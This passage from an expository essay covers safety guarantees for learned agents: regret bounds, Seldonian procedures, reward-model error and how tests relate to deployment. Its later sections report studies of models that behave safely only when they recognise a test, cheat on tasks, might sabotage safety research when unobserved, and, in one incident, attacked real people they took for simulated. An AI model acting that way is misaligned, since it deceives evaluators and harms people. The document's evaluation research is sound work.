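Limiting β alone is not enough. Suppose a true model guarantees that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The model allows a reward of 0.9, so the error relative to the model is zero, but the agent overestimates its reward by 0.1 in every round.

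To control both quantities, the estimator works like a betting market. Each model is a bettor that reliably profits if the model is true and the market's odds are far from its predictions. Another bettor profits when the predicted rewards are too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can win more than this total, which limits both kinds of error.

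For 1,000 models, a million rounds and δ = 0.0001, β is about 17 and α about 6,000. If dec(ε) is about ε, the regret is at most about 14,000, or 1.4% of the maximum. Increasing the number of models to a million raises the bound by only about 1,500.

The corresponding lower bounds are looser. If dec(ε) shrinks like √ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound only like √T. Together the bounds still determine which classes are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than some power of T below 1. A class is learnable if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and good enough estimates are possible, and it is not learnable if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every such power.

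Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Their regret bound over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Regret has to be measured against a guaranteed value here, because for some of these environments any bound relative to the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with H.

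### An agent can waste its good luck

The essay's author nevertheless considers the guarantees for such agents "pretty weak". The problem arises when the agent cares about the observations themselves. Suppose again that each 1 adds a loss of 10 and the bad action adds a loss of 1, and let the class contain only bandits whose probabilities lie in given ranges. An opponent who chooses every observation can inflict a loss of 10 per round by always producing a 1. If the observations instead alternate between 0 and 1, they produce an average loss of 5 per round. A policy that plays the bad action whenever the observations alternate then loses 6 per round. Because this is less than the 10 per round possible under the model, the policy has no regret against the model, even though in a world that really alternates it could have lost only 5 per round.

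More detailed models can close this gap. They can be incomplete, but they have to account for most of what goes well in the environment. For the square-free sequence, a model only needs the rule that every position divisible by 4 or 9 is 0. The opponent can then put a 1 in at most two thirds of the positions, so the good action limits the loss to about 6.67 per round. A policy that plays the bad action on the square-free sequence, which has a 1 in about 61% of positions, loses about 7.08 per round and exceeds that limit. If the model included only the rule about 4, the limit would be 7.5 and the policy would pass.

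The essay illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a stove burns. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, and no model in its class explains this good fortune. Its total reward is now above anything the models guarantee, so it can touch the stove again without violating the regret bound.

One might add models in which the stove always burns the agent and the average loss from the rest of the world is at most some amount c, but the average has to be taken over some time frame. A rule such as "at least 35 good observations in every 100" fails if the runs of good and bad observations keep getting longer. An average over the agent's whole life would make the model depend on how long that life is, and such models can be impossible to test. For example, the agent would have to spend half its life being burned to check whether the stove then starts turning things to gold.

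In a reply below the essay, a commenter defends some of this behaviour as exploration, comparing it to the work of early chemists, whose experiments may have looked foolish. The author answers that this agent has already touched the stove many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't cancel what it has learned. The commenter concedes that the regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove, but argues that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. The commenter then proposes the stricter requirement that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal when the true model contains a little noise. This requirement fails because a vague model and a more detailed one can both be true while no single policy is optimal for both.

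### The price in reward and computation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for small problems without changing states. In one experiment, one arm wins 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the 70% arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The robust agent assigns no probability to the world being risky and prepares for the worse case. When 99% of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, as did a Bayesian agent that knew the 99% figure and always took the action with the highest expected reward. When the Bayesian agent instead started with a 1% prior on risk, it suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. But when 99% of worlds were safe, the robust agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

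The algorithms behind Appel and Kosoy's bounds may take far too long to run. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case where a learner's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. In this case, arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that restricts the average outcome of each arm and leaves the rest to the opponent.

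Their simpler algorithm plays one arm for a block of n rounds, choosing the arm with the best worst-case reward under its current guess about the equations. If the average outcome contradicts the guess, the algorithm widens the guess to allow it. This happens in only about ln n blocks. In the other blocks, the reward falls short by at most about 1/√n per round. For a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 give a regret of about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A better algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence against the guess is strong enough, which reduces the regret over T rounds to order √T, or about 1,000 in this example. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement using the authors' notes.

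Kosoy and Pathak count a learner as efficient only if its regret also grows no faster than T raised to some fixed exponent below 1. Without this condition, an algorithm that needs exponential time could qualify by postponing its calculations until enough rounds had passed for its running time to be polynomial in the number of rounds. Its average regret would still vanish.

Small changes to the special case make learning NP-hard, so an efficient learner is very unlikely to exist. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability vectors of a given length) instead of a ball, or if the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In these cases, even somebody who knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the arm with the best guarantee. In another example, that arm is easy to find once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still computationally hard.

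## How should a safety property of a learned agent be stated?

The sentence "this agent is safe" can describe a finished policy or the training procedure that produced it. Suppose a robot cart has to carry medicine along busy hospital corridors without getting in anyone's way. People keep right in some hospitals and left in others. A cart that always keeps right is safe where people keep right, even if its designer chose the side by tossing a coin. A *policy claim*, such as "this cart is safe where people keep right", can therefore be true of a lucky constant policy. A *procedure claim*, such as "this training method produces safe carts", has to hold in both kinds of hospital, so it is false of a method that always produces keep-right carts.

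### Proving that one policy is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to prove policy claims. They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks the system against both. The result is a claim of the form

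in world model M, policy π violates specification S with probability at most ε.

The proposal places no conditions on how the policy came about, so the policy could be a neural network that nobody understands or the result of a coin toss. The verifier accepts the keep-right cart in a model where people keep right and rejects it in one where they keep left. Even if the policy was chosen by luck, its certificate rests on this check against the model. The hospital then needs evidence that M accurately models its corridors.

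Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a causal model that experts have fully audited is at level 3. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. For a policy, this is a uniform guarantee over all environments. It suits properties of the system's own outputs, such as "the cart's control program never sets the motor above walking speed". Whether the cart hits anyone also depends on the people in the corridor, so guaranteeing that it won't requires a model of them.

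Small errors in the model add up. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 90% for 1,000 steps, 37% for 10,000 and less than 0.01% for 100,000. A cart that makes ten decisions a second takes 100,000 steps in under three hours.

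Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but more reliable. Second, AI systems that could carry out elaborate harmful plans would need accurate predictions, so if such systems are possible, accurate models should be possible too. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit.

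The argument about harmful plans is the least convincing. A plan needs accurate predictions only for the steps it involves, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way the system could do harm. A burglar can know enough about a building to break in without knowing enough to prove that no break-in is possible. The point about assumptions is correct, but an assumption can be explicit and still be false.

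People are especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to cover them all, an approach similar to Appel and Kosoy's robust models. But this can make a specification impossible to meet. If the set includes jumping in front of a moving cart, no one can guarantee that a moving cart will never hit anyone. The designer then has to exclude that behaviour or weaken the specification, for example to "never hits anyone who leaves it two metres to brake".

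The proofs are becoming less of an obstacle. In 2024 they took specialists a lot of work, and the paper proposed training AI systems to do most of it. AI systems can now prove research-level theorems in a form that a computer can check. This makes it easier to show that a cart is safe in a given model of the hospital, but not to show that the model is accurate.

A parked cart would satisfy most safety specifications, so the paper's example specification for a self-driving car covers functionality as well as safety.

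### Guarantees for a training procedure

A training procedure takes in data and returns a policy. *Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, are procedures that limit the probability of returning an unacceptable one. In the definition that UMass, the University of Massachusetts, gives on its website, the user describes each kind of undesirable behaviour with a function g. A policy θ is unacceptable if g(θ) > 0. The user also chooses a maximum probability of failure, δ. If a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns for data D, the algorithm must satisfy

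P(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ δ

whatever distribution the data come from. The probability is over the random data and any random choices the algorithm makes. UMass explains that the guarantee isn't absolute because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

Suppose a cart is unacceptable if it forces somebody to step aside on more than 5% of trips. Then g(θ) is the percentage of trips on which this happens, minus 5%. A procedure that ignores the data and always returns the keep-right cart will return an unacceptable cart every time in a hospital where people keep left. It therefore fails the definition, although its cart would be acceptable where people keep right.

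An algorithm can meet the definition by using some of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. Suppose it returns the candidate only if the candidate completes 60 fresh trips without forcing anyone to step aside, and otherwise returns "no solution found". An unacceptable candidate passes with probability at most 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%, so the algorithm satisfies δ = 5%. This is true however the algorithm chose the candidate, provided that the trips are independent and typical of the hospital. Because the algorithm tests only one candidate, it doesn't need the extra trips required when choosing the best of many.

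An algorithm that always answers "no solution found" also satisfies the definition, even with δ = 0. Like the keep-right procedure, it ignores the data, but it is safe in every hospital, so testing it in more environments doesn't expose the problem. The guarantee also needs a usefulness clause that sets a minimum probability of returning a policy when a good one is available.

The test with 60 trips is not very useful by this standard. A candidate that forces somebody to step aside on only 1% of trips passes it about 55% of the time. A test with 181 trips that allows up to four bad ones also keeps δ just under 5%, but the same candidate passes it about 96% of the time. Both tests give the same safety guarantee, so a designer who looked only at δ would have no reason to run the extra 121 trips.

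δ limits the probability that a run of the procedure returns an unacceptable policy, which is different from the probability that a returned policy is unacceptable. Suppose poor training makes every candidate force people to step aside on 6% of trips. The 60-trip test then accepts a candidate in only about 2.4% of runs, which is well within the limit, but every cart it accepts is unacceptable. If the developer repeats the whole procedure with new data until it returns a cart, an unacceptable cart is certain to get through eventually, and the probability that one has done so reaches about 50% after 28 runs. A procedure claim should therefore state how many attempts it covers.

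### Low test error and high regret

The order of the quantifiers matters for procedure claims just as it does for regret bounds. Many AI systems learn from a *reward model*, which is itself the product of training and predicts how good each action is. Developers can measure its average error on test data, but a small error doesn't always lead to good behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper from the 2025 ICML conference, calls this an *error-regret mismatch*. It proves two results that seem to conflict:

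- If the reward model's expected test error is low enough, even the worst-case regret of the resulting policy is low.
- For any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions for which regret can still be high.

In the first result, the required error can depend on the data distribution. In the second, the error is fixed first, and there is then a distribution for which it is not low enough.

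Both effects already appear when an agent makes a single choice from a finite list of actions. Let R(a) be the true reward of action a, R̂(a) the reward model's estimate, and D(a) the share of the data that concerns a. The expected test error is

e = Σ D(a) |R̂(a) − R(a)|, summed over all actions a.

The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. If another action is really better, the estimates for these two actions must be wrong by at least the difference in their true rewards. Suppose every action makes up at least a share p of the data. The two errors then add up to at most e/p, so

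regret ≤ e/p.

If p is 0.001, an error of at most 0.0001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1. Dividing Bayesian regret by an environment's prior weight works the same way and has the same weakness when the weight is very small.

A reward model with an expected error of 0.01 can still lead to high regret. Suppose 99% of the data concerns driving along the corridor, which has a reward of 0.9, and 1% concerns a shortcut through an operating theatre, which has a reward of 0. The reward model is exactly right about the corridor but gives the shortcut a reward of 1. Its expected error is 0.01, but the cart takes the shortcut every time and has a regret of 0.9. Requiring an error of 0.001 wouldn't solve the problem, because the shortcut might make up only 0.1% of the data.

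Covering every action is harder for systems with many possible outputs. If a chatbot can give a million different answers, at least one makes up no more than a millionth of the data. The bound e/p then guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only if the error is at most one ten-millionth.

As a precaution, developers often penalise a new policy for moving away from an older one. This is done in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains chatbots with a reward model based on people's judgements. The paper proves that similar problems persist even with such penalties. Suppose the older policy takes the shortcut 1% of the time, and the penalty is λ times the relative entropy between the new policy and the old one. The policy with the highest penalised reward multiplies each action's old probability by e^(R̂/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of taking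 the shortcut rises to 2.7% with λ = 0.1 and to 99.6% with λ = 0.01. The penalty helps only if it is strong enough for the errors in the reward model, and the developer doesn't know what those errors are.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on what the agent actually does. Once the cart took the shortcut, the new data would show that this was a mistake. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that this training gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur. It adds that some methods for supervising AI systems aim to guarantee a property such as honesty in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. If ε is 0.01% and a system makes ten million decisions a day, that still allows 1,000 failures a day. Where one failure could be catastrophic, the safety claim has to limit the probability of any failure over the whole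 period of use.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Like a delayed learner, an AI model could behave differently after its tests than during them, for example by acting safely only when its situation looks like a test. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes the ability to distinguish training from deployment and comply selectively as a worst-case kind of failure outside the training distribution.

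*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like contexts. The paper proves that an average score can't reveal it. Suppose one policy is always safe in tests and never in deployment, while another is safe half the time in both. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of both contexts, each policy scores 50%. In another example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in deployment. If recognising tests reduces scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in deployment is 25%.

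A test record can still support a claim about deployment if the tests are hard enough to recognise. Suppose a model fails in 5% of tests and 25% of real cases. Somebody who has one situation of each kind, but doesn't know which is which, could run a copy of the model on both. They could guess that the situation where it fails is the real one, and toss a coin if it fails in both or neither. They would be right 60% of the time, which is one half plus half the gap between the failure rates. In general, if nobody can identify the real situation with an accuracy above a, the failure rate in deployment can exceed the rate in tests by at most

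2a − 1.

If the best possible accuracy is 50%, the two rates are equal. If it is 100%, the tests set no limit on failures in deployment.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to make tests hard to recognise. They simulated a coding assistant inside an AI company and asked models to tell its transcripts from records of real use. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time. If no one could do better, failure rates on such tasks could differ by at most 24 percentage points between the simulation and real use. But the transcripts that tested for sabotage of safety research still looked more like tests than the real records did. The researchers found no sabotage, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

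Better simulation can't remove every clue. Souly and colleagues note that many of the most dangerous tasks probably don't occur in deployment yet, so the task itself can suggest a test. Accuracy is also higher in some broader comparisons. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), four open-source models scored about 0.8 on a measure equivalent to accuracy on random pairs. At that level, failure rates could differ by 60 points. Even these figures may be too low, because a model's answers may not reflect everything it can recognise.

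Some models bring up, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. In Souly and colleagues' tests, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, so monitoring them in use is more important. The underlying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

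Recognising a test doesn't distort the result if the model behaves the same way regardless. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative, but they suggest that a test's wording can change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

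Models can also do worse in safety tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found this for all six models they compared in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

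A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought nothing was real.

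Checking whether a model mentions being tested is not enough. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses such mentions as a diagnostic, but warns that their absence is not evidence that the model hasn't noticed. Looking inside the model can reveal more. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

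More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes tests that start from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. These tests give good evidence about situations that have already occurred, but less about new uses. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* adds that checking any measure of a test's realism requires data from deployment. Until such data exist, a developer whose model can recognise the tests has evidence only about how the model behaves in tests.

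### A template for safety claims

The claim "the agent learns to avoid harm" doesn't specify where, how reliably or for how long. Seven additions make it possible to check. The table applies them to the hospital cart, counting any collision with a person as harm.

| Part of the claim | What it should state | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Class | the environments it covers | hospitals where trips are independent and a given cart's chance of a collision stays the same |
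| Source of randomness | what the probability is over | the test trips and the trips after them |
| Confidence | how often the claim may fail | at most 1.2% of the time |
| Horizon | how long it lasts | the first 1,000 trips after the test |
| Finite-time bound | how much harm is allowed in that time | no collisions |
| Usefulness clause | what a good agent must be able to achieve | a sufficiently safe and punctual cart passes at least 97% of the time |
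| Evidence for the class | why the real world should belong to it | records from the hospital's own corridors |

Suppose the procedure trains one cart, stops all further learning, and tests it on 30,000 trips. It approves the cart only if there are no collisions and at least 97% of deliveries are on time. Ten carts running the same policy could finish the test in 150 days if each made 20 trips a day. The vague claim then becomes:

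*In every hospital in the class, the probability that the procedure approves a cart policy that then causes a collision in its first 1,000 trips is at most 1.2%. If the trained policy has a collision rate of at most one in a million trips and delivers at least 99% of its loads on time, the procedure approves it with probability at least 97%.*

To check the figure of 1.2%, let x be the probability that the policy completes 1,000 trips without a collision. It passes the collision test with probability x³⁰ and then has a collision in the next 1,000 trips with probability 1 − x. The probability of both is x³⁰(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of about 1.2% at x = 30/31. The limit therefore holds for every collision rate, however the policy was trained.

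If we extend the horizon from the next 1,000 trips to the next 30,000, the same calculation gives a limit of 25%. A perfect record can therefore support a strong claim only about a period much shorter than the test.

The usefulness clause excludes a parked cart, which would never deliver anything on time. A policy with a collision rate of one in a million trips has about a 97% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a collision. If its true rate of on-time deliveries is 99%, more than 97% of its deliveries in the test will almost certainly be on time. The clause doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a policy. That would require a separate learning guarantee, such as a PAC bound for the training algorithm.

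The mathematics can't show that the hospital belongs to the class. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a self-driving car's safety record could become a poor guide if other drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them. Hospital staff might likewise stop moving out of the cart's way. If an attendant walks beside each cart during the test, people may also be more careful than they will be later, and a sophisticated cart could learn to recognise the attendant. The hospital should therefore run the test under ordinary working conditions, compare later trips with the test records, and have the cart stop and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Without this evidence, the hospital can claim only that the cart completed 30,000 test trips without a collision.
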